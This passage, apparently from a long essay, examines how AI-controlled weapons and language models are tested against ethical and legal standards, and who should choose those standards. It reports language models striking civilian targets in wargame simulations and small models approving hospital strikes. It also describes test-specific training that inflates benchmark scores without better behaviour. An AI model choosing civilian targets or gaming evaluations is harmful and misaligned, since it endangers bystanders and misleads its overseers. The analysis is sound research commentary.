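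### A drone that did its job too well

In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) went further and scored a working system. Their team includes staff from Kitware, and DARPA funded the research. They too start from the five principles, which they divide into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 things that a simulator can record. They tested a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks what it finds. It flew 215 versions of the mission, which differed in the direction of approach, how well hidden the targets were, and the number and distance of nearby civilians.

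The drone was good at recognising objects, civilians and enemy forces, and it usually completed the mission. But it often marked targets with bystanders next to them, even in versions the researchers rated as easy. They conclude that it shouldn't operate where civilians are likely to be. The drone would have passed an ordinary performance test, so the result is a good argument for testing conduct separately.

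Each condition, such as rain or altitude, gets a difficulty score from 0 to 100, and the difficulty of the whole run is the lowest of these scores. This rule ensures that a drone gets no credit for a hard test when part of it was easy. But in the researchers' example table for spotting vehicles, a flight in the heaviest rain and fog, eight hours from midday, would have a difficulty of only 10 if the drone flew at the lowest altitude. A run that counts as easy may therefore have been hard in every respect but one, so failures in easy runs are slightly weaker evidence against the drone than they seem.

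A drone can also raise its score by failing a check. In a worked example, a drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30, the lowest of the three. On its second run it fails the easiest check, which the program then leaves out, so the score rises to 50. Its average over both runs is 40, whereas a drone that passed every check would have averaged 30. Diller and colleagues also report the share of checks passed, which falls from 100% to 83%, but a buyer who saw only the average score could choose the worse drone.

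"Ethical difficulty" here mostly means how hard it is to spot an object. On the researchers' five-point scale, finding an object in an open field on a clear day is a 1, and finding it among clutter in the rain is a 5. Rain adds factual uncertainty, but the convoy case is morally hardest in perfect weather, when the drone can clearly see the two civilians in the taxi. Civilian density comes closer to the moral problem, but the test checks only whether the drone avoided marking a target near bystanders, not whether the target was worth the risk to them.

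### Ethics, or agreement with the designers?

A readiness score measures how closely a weapon's conduct matches a standard that its designers wrote down. Whether it also measures ethics depends on the standard. Suppose a drone strikes the man who was paid to lay roadside bombs and is now ploughing a field. A lawyer who follows the American manual could give the strike a 1, while one who follows the Red Cross's guidance could give the same behaviour a 0.

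Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, show how much can depend on a detail of the scoring. The three work at the University of New South Wales, another of DARPA's contractors. They imagine a weapon that faces two kinds of mission and ask in which of them an army should prefer to use it. The missions differ on two measures, force protection (protecting one's own troops) and proportionality. Mission 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and mission 2 averages 8 and 10. The researchers tried three ways of weighting the measures:

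| How the weights arise | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From how much each measure varies in simulation | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| From the gap between the simulation and an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| From how informative each measure is compared with the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Using the expert's estimates reverses the ranking. Mission 1 comes first whenever force protection has a weight above about 0.46, and two of the three methods give it a weight close to that.

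None of these weights reflects a judgement about how much proportionality matters. The method with the expert gives a measure more weight the further the expert's estimates are from the simulation. If the expert had agreed exactly with the simulation about proportionality, proportionality would have had no weight. Weighting by variation has a disturbing consequence, which Akay and colleagues acknowledge: if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and so should count for less. They answer that a decision maker has already built the importance of each measure into its scale. This moves the moral choice to an earlier step, where a reader of the final score is less likely to notice it. They also suggest that a weapon could use the same method to decide by itself whether to fire, which seems premature.

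*SEED-SET* (2026) is more explicit about where the standard comes from. Its method for testing autonomous systems learns what the user regards as good behaviour, then searches for revealing scenarios. The method assumes that users report their preferences honestly, and it uses language models in place of human judges to save time. DARPA's definition of military operational values similarly covers whatever principles "are considered important" and guide military personnel. DARPA adds that following the commander's intent is a key part of the programme, but that intent may itself be bad.

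Agreement with a published standard is still worth measuring. A commander can learn from it what the weapon will probably do, and critics get something definite to challenge. Where all the main theories agree, as they do about an overlooked field hospital, a weapon that meets the standard is also doing what each of them requires. For cases on which experts disagreed widely, such as the attack on the headquarters, testers could score the same conduct against several standards and publish all the results. A drone that waited for the taxi might get full marks from a just war theorist and slightly lower ones from a consequentialist, and a buyer would learn more from the two scores than from their average.

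### Language models with a list of targets

Inspectors can't read a learned model's principles as they could read hand-written rules, so they have to infer those principles mainly from the model's behaviour. Researchers have tested large language models on military decisions more than other kinds of learned model. Armies have considered using large language models mainly for planning. One American project, Thunderforge, aims to have them draft operation plans and simulate possible courses of action.

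Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three language models run imaginary countries in a crisis. Each simulation had six countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on *dual-use* targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, setting the crisis in the South China Sea, eastern Europe or the Middle East.

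| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked undisguised civilian targets. Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of deaths, based on three real attacks on similar targets, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The number of civilian strikes varied a lot between models but little between settings. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing between models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. For civilian strikes, though, only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically significant.

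The set-up makes the results look worse than they are. A run allowed up to 252 actions (six countries, 14 turns, three actions each), and a single civilian strike made the whole run count as a breach. Countries that picked actions at random would have made 42 such strikes per run, so even LLaMA-3.1 avoided most of them. Drinkall acknowledges that including so many strikes in the list of actions may have encouraged aggression. The models are also old now. None of this excuses bombing a refugee camp, but the figures can't be used to estimate how often a newer model would do it, or to predict how a drone's targeting software would behave.

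### Knowing the law and applying it

Two tests from 2026 deal with the laws of war more directly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the laws of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%. Refusals counted as failures but were rare.

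These scores mostly show that the models can recognise a rule. One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" advantage. The right answer is that the strike may go ahead only if the harm isn't excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is the part experts disagree about. A model that recognises the law may still be far from following it. GPT-4o shared first place here but chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's runs. Johns and colleagues themselves say that a high score isn't evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

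*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model recommended what to do, and military lawyers wrote checklists for judging whether the recommendations were lawful. In cases where a legal limit applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three large open models scored between 76% and 82%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%, and often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total across all the models.

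Three of the nine models, including the two with the highest scores, were also the judges who applied the lawyers' checklists. The checklists and the need for a majority on each verdict limit favouritism, but the small differences between the top scores are still not very reliable. The gap between large and small models is too wide for favouritism to explain.

That gap matters for weapons, because a drone that loses its link can use only the computer it carries. To fit a model onto a small computer, engineers often *quantise* it, which means storing its internal numbers with fewer bits. Li and colleagues measured what this did to legal compliance:

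| Small model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

Even when compressed to 4 bits, the models took 17 to 20 seconds on average, well over the five seconds the researchers allowed for a tactical decision. Weapons reviewers would learn little about a compressed model from testing the original, so they need to test the exact version that will fly, on the hardware it will use.

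Refusals were a poor sign of good judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8%, yet Claude complied with the law more often. The three commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one from the former Soviet Union, even though the violence was similar. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the refusals come from filters for sensitive topics, in which case a tester who counted refusals as ethical conduct would be measuring the filters.

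### Do trained principles carry over?

No test can include every situation, so whether a weapon keeps to its principles depends heavily on whether a model that has learned a principle in one setting will apply it in another. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and it is mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is very different from being tempted to misbehave. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that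 test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

The last result is a warning for anyone who builds a readiness score. DARPA wants to make its tools public, which would let outsiders check them but also let manufacturers train their weapons on them. A drone that had been trained on thousands of published variants of the convoy scenario could reach a high level without behaving any better in other situations. Reviewers would need scenarios that the manufacturer had never seen, and would have to keep replacing them.

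Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less hopeful. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. Lindsey's team study what happens inside a model, which might one day let reviewers check its principles without relying only on its behaviour. They report that a complete account of a model's workings has proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate its internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team don't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

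Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey studied a weapon. Kutasov and colleagues taught a model through advice, stories and explanations, which requires a model that can read. Software that finds propane tanks or armoured vehicles in a camera image has learned from labelled pictures, and nobody can explain to it why it should spare the people beside them. A language model that directed a drone could learn from explanations, but an army would be training it to kill some people and spare others. Neither study tested whether a model keeps to that kind of distinction on a battlefield that differs from its training.

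## Who should choose the principles?

Even a perfect test would show only that a weapon follows the principles somebody gave it. Commanders, military lawyers, engineers, governments and AI companies now share in choosing those principles, often without consulting one another. Voters influence the choice through their governments, and diplomats in Geneva have spent more than ten years discussing rules that would apply to every army.

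There are two good reasons to let a particular group choose the principles. It may know more than others about the question, or the people who have to live with the choice may have authorised it. Every national group has a weak claim to that authorisation, because the people with the most to lose are those near the target, who are usually foreigners and never had a say.

### Commanders, lawyers and engineers

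A commander chooses where and when the weapon searches and what it may attack there. He knows the mission, and a court can punish him for an unlawful attack, so he has a stronger claim to choose the principles than an adviser who risks nothing. But Statman and colleagues found that officers disagree widely about how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack. If commanders chose the principles, the safety of people living near a target would depend on who was on duty. A commander also cannot impose a restraint that the software doesn't support, such as sparing children when nobody trained the model to detect them.

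Military lawyers carry out weapons reviews and advise on individual targets. The case for letting them choose the principles rests on their knowledge of the law. A lawyer can tell a commander that the American law of war manual permits a strike on a man who laid bombs for pay and is now ploughing his field, but legal training gives her no special insight into whether the strike would be right. Military lawyers also work for the government that wants the weapon, so they may not be impartial.

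Engineers choose the training images, the confidence threshold and the error measure, perhaps without thinking of these as moral choices. They understand these settings better than anyone else, but they weren't appointed to decide how many deaths would be acceptable in an attack on a headquarters. It would be better for engineers to explain in plain words what each setting does and for someone with more authority to choose it.

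Engineers can also refuse to take part. *Taming the Killer Robot* (Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt) describes how Google's staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video. Google gave up its contract, but other contractors carried on with the work, so the protest had much less influence on what the Pentagon would use than on what Google would build.

### Governments and voters

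An elected government has the best claim of the national candidates, since voters can remove it. In the United States the main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum level. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Tan argued in July 2026 that the Pentagon's definitions need an update but not an overhaul.

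A directive is an internal order, so a defense secretary can replace it without asking Congress. Pete Hegseth, the secretary in 2026, has made speed a priority. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that he wants the new command to deal with a purchasing system that can't keep up with technological change. By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Officials racing to meet a deadline have a reason to cut reviews short, though faster purchasing doesn't have to mean weaker reviews.

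Official positions can also reverse, as the US military's did on the presumption of civilian status when it revised its 2015 manual in 2023. A weapon programmed before the revision could have followed a different rule from one programmed after it, though the moral arguments had not changed.

Voters rarely get to decide anything this specific. An army could survey them, but in a survey by Statman and colleagues, members of the public gave extreme answers more often than experts did. In later surveys, the public's answers also varied with their politics, so a weapon that tracked public opinion might become more dangerous to bystanders after an election. Any such survey would also leave out the people in the area where the drone is used.

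The public is better placed to answer broader questions, such as whether its army should have weapons that hunt people at all. Voters can hold a reasonable view on that without technical knowledge, such as the blast radius of a particular bomb.

### What the official lists leave open

Governments have mostly responded to this question by publishing lists of principles. The US defence department adopted five principles for military AI, and NATO adopted six in 2021. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt propose eleven, partly as an alternative to a ban. The table matches the principles from the three lists by subject.

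| Subject | US defence department | NATO | Galliott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer for the results | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Human control and accountability |
| Others can inspect how it works | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Justified and explainable |
| It works dependably | Reliable | Reliability | Certified safe and secure |
| People can contain a failure | Governable | Governability | Malfunction-ready |
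| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Avoid unjust bias |
| Law | – | Lawfulness | Nationally compliant |
| Other matters | – | – | Socially accepted and politically legitimised; interoperable with allies; ethical by design; lets soldiers flourish; sensitive to the environment |

An engineer could not work out from any of these headings whom a weapon may kill. In the American list, "responsible" means using "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In the case of the drone above the convoy and the two civilians in the taxi, three officers could all use judgement and care and still decide differently. One estimates carefully that the shells will kill ten people in the town, and strikes at once. Another waits for the taxi to pass and risks losing the convoy, because to her, care means accepting some loss to spare civilians, as Walzer's double intention requires. The third follows McMahan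 and has concluded that his country is fighting an unjust war, so he lets the convoy go. An inspector who had only that phrase to go by could not fail any of them.

Two of the other American principles leave the choice of moral theory open for a different reason. "Equitable" means minimising *unintended* bias, so it doesn't apply to an army that deliberately ranks its own soldiers' lives above those of foreign civilians, as Kasher and Yadlin recommended. "Governable" means that people can shut down a system that behaves in *unintended* ways. A weapon that massacres a village exactly as its makers intended would satisfy that principle, although it would break the law. The list regulates how faithfully a weapon carries out a choice and leaves the choice to the army. "Traceable" is probably the most useful of the five in a moral dispute, because good records let outsiders work out what the army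 chose.

Galliott and colleagues say that armed forces may deploy military AI only in a just conflict, although the laws of war do not require soldiers to fight only in just conflicts. They refer to six conditions for a just conflict but list only five: right authority, right intention, reasonable hope, proportionality and last resort. The missing condition is presumably just cause, the one on which the two sides in a war are least likely to agree.

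They admit that principles can't specify how they should be applied, and they offer theirs as necessary but not sufficient conditions. Some of the eleven can be made concrete. For instance, a malfunction-ready weapon might shut itself down when it recognises a known fault, or break off an attack when it detects a protected symbol. But the list requires human control "without necessarily calling for a human to be in or on the loop" when the weapon kills. A government could therefore adopt all eleven and still field the kind of weapon that many people hope such a list would prevent.

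### A company refuses

AI companies have become candidates to choose the principles because armies want to use their general-purpose models. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude could be set up to identify a military target, check that it meets the criteria for an attack and launch the strike. Anthropic's contracts forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The company also builds restrictions into Claude, partly by training it on a constitution.

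Claude was the first leading AI model to run inside the US government's classified networks. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the freedom to use commercial models for "all lawful use cases". Anthropic refused, objecting in particular to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that attack without human intervention. In February Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which stops the military and its contractors from using Claude. That label is usually applied to foreign adversaries.

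Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the measures and called the label retaliation for criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one.

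The appeals court majority in Washington relied on a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk in terms of sabotage and other manipulation of a product. The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation already under way. The judges concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also held that the president and the secretary must "determine how best to balance the competing risks".

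That is a good argument against letting a company choose an army's principles. Nobody elected Anthropic, and its directors answer to shareholders. But a company that withholds its model only takes an option away, as minimally just AI does, and that needs less authority than deciding whom a weapon kills. The company may also know better than its customer how often the model makes mistakes.

Restrictions inside the model raise a harder problem than terms in a contract, which a planner can read before deciding whether to buy a different model. If a planner first learns during an operation that the model won't do a task, there is no time to replace it, and people may die as a result. This is a good reason to test for such refusals in advance or use another supplier. The courts disagreed about whether the government may go further and keep every defence contractor from using the model.

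Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In a supporting brief, 17 former national security officials argued that the Pentagon had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the American commitment to keep military AI within international law. On 20 November, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, but the court had not yet decided.

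The Pentagon's phrase "all lawful use cases" would make the law, as the government's lawyers interpret it, the only limit. The government would then decide any case where law and morality differ, including that of the girl with the goats.

Company rules are also easy to change, so relying on a company to keep AI out of autonomous weapons means relying on its future managers too. In 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google promised not to pursue weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people. Galliott and colleagues found the promise ambiguous, because Google still wanted Pentagon contracts, and they note that its ethics board lasted barely more than a week. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

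### Adversaries and allies

Galliott and colleagues' first principle is that a weapon's rules should reflect the values of the society it serves. In a democracy, this gives voters, courts and journalists a way to object. In an authoritarian state, the government decides what counts as society's values, and the same principle could justify a weapon that protects the regime. Galliott and colleagues would answer that they mean legitimate institutions under the rule of law, and that their principles also require respect for the international order. But an authoritarian government also considers itself legitimate, so the principle can't settle a dispute with such a government.

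The bigger practical difference is in what outsiders can check. The Zaporizhzhia drone's onboard computer was unencrypted, and investigators could not otherwise have read what its makers had trained it to attack. Anthropic took the US defence department to court and won once, which a Russian company would be unlikely to manage against Russia's defence ministry. Democracies also keep their targeting software secret, so their published principles deserve some doubt too.

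Allies have a more immediate problem, since their weapons have to work together. Galliott and colleagues call a shared commitment to the laws of war a key condition for this, and expect close partners such as the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to adopt common principles first. NATO's principle of lawfulness covers national and international law "as applicable". The allies need this qualification because they have not all accepted the same treaties, but it means that two allies' drones can follow different rules under the same principle, even when flying together.

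Suppose an Australian drone and an American one are searching the same valley. The Australian drone detects the man who used to lay bombs, and its software classes him as a civilian because he is ploughing. If the Australian drone passes on only his position and his record, the American software may class him as a target and attack. Australia would then have followed its own rule but helped to kill someone the rule protects. If the drone passes on the label "civilian" instead, the American commander would be relying on a legal judgement that his own lawyers might reject.

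Allied armies have dealt with similar differences among soldiers. In Afghanistan, many NATO governments placed restrictions, called caveats, on what their troops could do, and commanders gave the forbidden tasks to someone else. Engineers could write such caveats into software, and a swarm could pass a refused task to another country's drone in less than a second. The refusing country would not carry out the attack itself, but the target would be no safer. Caveats would protect people only if they also covered shared data, or if all the allies adopted the strictest version of each rule. The second option would let any ally veto a type of attack for the whole coalition.

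### Three-thirty in the morning in Geneva

Only rules that states make together would give both sides of a future war a say, so the UN talks on autonomous weapons are important even though they move slowly. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from a draft text, and a year later more than 70 backed the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2026 the expert group adopted a non-binding report, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a breakthrough and Løvold calls heavily watered down.

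The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states would have accepted a deadline of one year. By Thursday, Løvold reports, opponents had put the main parts of the proposal in brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the drafters tried a "framework protocol", but few delegates seemed to know what the term meant. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning they offered to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

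The parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and raised procedural objections. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol.

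Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the conference. Jurist makes a weaker claim, describing the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating an instrument. The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a higher number for a UN General Assembly resolution, which is easier to support because such resolutions do not oblige states to give up any weapon.

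A democracy and an authoritarian state did the most to weaken the text, for overlapping reasons, so the division did not follow political systems. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the reluctant countries are those that have the technology. This explains the result better than moral disagreement does. The dispute was about whether to accept new legal limits on weapons that some of the states expect to need. Nobody in Geneva is reported to have rejected the protection of civilians or defended a particular theory of just war.

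### Limits without a shared theory

People can agree on a rule while keeping different reasons for it. The American philosopher John Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus." States reached one on weapons in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons without first deciding whether Michael Walzer's just war theory or consequentialism was right about the ethics of war.

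It works best for specific rules. A treaty could require every autonomous weapon to break off an attack when it detects a red cross, or to switch itself off after a set time or outside a set area. Such rules are compatible with every theory that permits war. The president of the conference, Julien Thöni, expects that over the next two years, weapons that the laws of war forbid will be separated from those that states may use under restrictions. Sorting the clearest cases, such as a weapon that nobody can direct at a military target, also requires no ethical theory.

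A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which Stop Killer Robots wants, is less neutral. A consequentialist would reject it if such weapons killed fewer bystanders than the artillery an army would otherwise use. Someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill someone would support the ban regardless of how many bystanders died.

States also reach agreement by choosing vague words. Governments that would never have agreed on a number accepted the word "excessive" in the rule on proportionality. This vagueness did less harm when soldiers applied the rule, because thousands of them interpreted it case by case and one officer's mistake stayed local. With an autonomous weapon, somebody has to turn the word into a setting before the war, and the whole fleet then follows that person's interpretation. A new treaty built on phrases such as "meaningful human control" would leave the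 same decision to whoever writes the software, unless it also required states to publish how they interpreted the phrase.

Trust is a further obstacle. A state loses little by sparing field hospitals even if its enemy does not, but it will hesitate to give up a useful weapon unless it can check that its enemy has done the same. Galliott and colleagues point out that inspectors could not tell whether a weapon is autonomous without close access to its technology. Counting missiles is much easier, because a software update cannot turn one kind of missile into another overnight.

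Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto, and Løvold thinks they will now have to. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a precedent. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States and Russia did not. In 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving.

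## Is it wrong to leave the decision to a machine, whatever its principles?

Many people who want a treaty think nobody should let a machine decide to kill a person, even if every state had agreed on the machine's principles and it followed them perfectly. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) quotes a warning from the United Nations and the Red Cross that we are "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning the autonomous targeting of humans.

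Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or another soldier kills a combatant. Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins had already tried to explain this in 2015 with Bradley Strawser, when they proposed two objections intended to hold however much the technology improves.

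### Judgement that nobody can write down

*Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a commentary on their paper, gives the first objection in three steps:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if programmers can write moral judgement down as rules.
2. Nobody can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules.
3. So a weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who followed Aristotle in thinking that generalisations about how to behave "hold only for the most part". However carefully someone writes a moral code, a case will turn up in which following it mechanically seems wrong. Arkin's governor has this problem, since it spared the soldiers at the funeral only because they were in a cemetery.

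The commentary casts doubt on the first premise, because a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone giving it a list of principles. The word "rules" is also ambiguous when applied to learned models. If rules are instructions that a person could write and read, the first premise is false, since nobody writes such instructions for a learned model. If rules include anything a computer can run, such as billions of learned numbers, the first premise is true, but McDowell's argument no longer supports the second premise, because he was writing about codes that people draw up.

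Purves and his co-authors also relied on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer following explicit instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge in human decisions. This argument is much weaker now that machine-learning models do many things their makers could not write instructions for. Whether these models judge well in unfamiliar cases has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed. The mixed results are a good reason to distrust today's weapons, but Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that did not depend on the state of the technology.

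Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, reaches a similar conclusion from experience. In August 2009 he was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped him. He still thinks a human must decide in close ground combat because, in his view, AI computes but does not judge. A child crouching by a road, for example, might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

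His own story is weak evidence for this, because it shows a trained human with good information judging wrongly. It is better evidence that humans can take responsibility for a decision in a way machines cannot, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

### Killing for the right reasons

Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine without any picks the wrong one 5% of the time. In this example from *Should We Stop Killer Robots?*, the machine makes 15 fewer mistakes in every 100 attacks. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second objection is meant to apply even then:

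1. People who kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it cannot regard anything as a reason.
3. So letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in one respect, even when it picks the right target.

They support the first premise with the example of a racist who joins an army to kill people he hates, but is careful to kill only legitimate targets. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys every rule although moral considerations mean nothing to him. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, even in a just war.

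*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) answers that a machine cannot act for bad reasons either. Ordinary troops will probably act for the right reasons, but some will act from hatred or revenge. The paper argues that a weapon that cannot do this is preferable, and that only ideal soldiers would do better. This deals with the case of the racist, but the sociopath is more like the machine, and the unease about him remains.

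Another reply is that the reasons that matter are those of the people who send the weapon. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a lawyer into a trial, because in each case someone deputises an agent they do not directly control. The philosopher Erich Riesen regards the weapon as an extension of human decision-making (*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blog of the APA, 2022). He thinks experiments are needed to find out whether it can reliably carry out judgements that people made beforehand.

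This reply works well for a drone sent against a known column of tanks. It is less convincing for one that searches a valley for hours, because the person who launched it had a reason to attack enemies in general but no reason to attack the particular man it targets.

The objection also has an odd consequence for landmines. It applies to a mine that could tell soldiers from children, because that mine would be choosing whom to kill without reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which makes no choice. Purves and his co-authors accept this, but they add that the first mine's more accurate targeting might outweigh the objection. They say the same of autonomous weapons that are much better than soldiers at avoiding mistakes. So on their account, the lack of reasons counts against such a weapon but doesn't settle whether to use it.

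### Respect for the people a weapon kills

Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow object on behalf of the target. Asaro holds that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified. Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that whatever we do to a person intentionally "must be aimed at him as a subject". Their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Even in war, attackers must respect the people they kill as human beings.
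2. This requires a person to consider the target and decide to kill him.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody does this.
4. So the killing is disrespectful, even if the target is lawful.

Sparrow himself sees a problem with the second premise. An officer who fires a missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know whom she will kill. Someone who lays a mine cannot know, because it is not yet determined who will step on it. If they can still respect their enemies, so can an officer who launches a drone.

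Sparrow therefore gives convention a larger role. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Whether an act expresses contempt depends partly on how people generally understand it. Sparrow argues that most people already see sending a robot to kill as deeply disrespectful, and that this shared view makes it so.

Polling partly supports him. Sobotta (2026) reproduces an Ipsos survey in which 60% of men and 63% of women opposed these weapons. Among the opponents, 66% said the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is about 40% of everyone surveyed, so the view is common but far from a consensus like the one about corpses.

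Simpson and Müller expect the revulsion to fade as robots become part of everyday life, much as shoppers got used to self-service checkouts. They note that few people now think artillery is more disrespectful than fighting face to face. If they are right, this version of the objection will no longer hold. But a society can choose to preserve a convention, for example through a ban.

In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Maciek Zając (2024) rejects the dignity objection altogether. He argues that an army that obeys the laws of war already respects enemy soldiers as much as fighting them allows. In his view, killing a combatant because he is a combatant is not arbitrary, and showing him mercy may endanger others. This is a good answer to Asaro but a weaker one to Shany and Shereshevsky, who care about the freedom to hold back even when the law permits killing.

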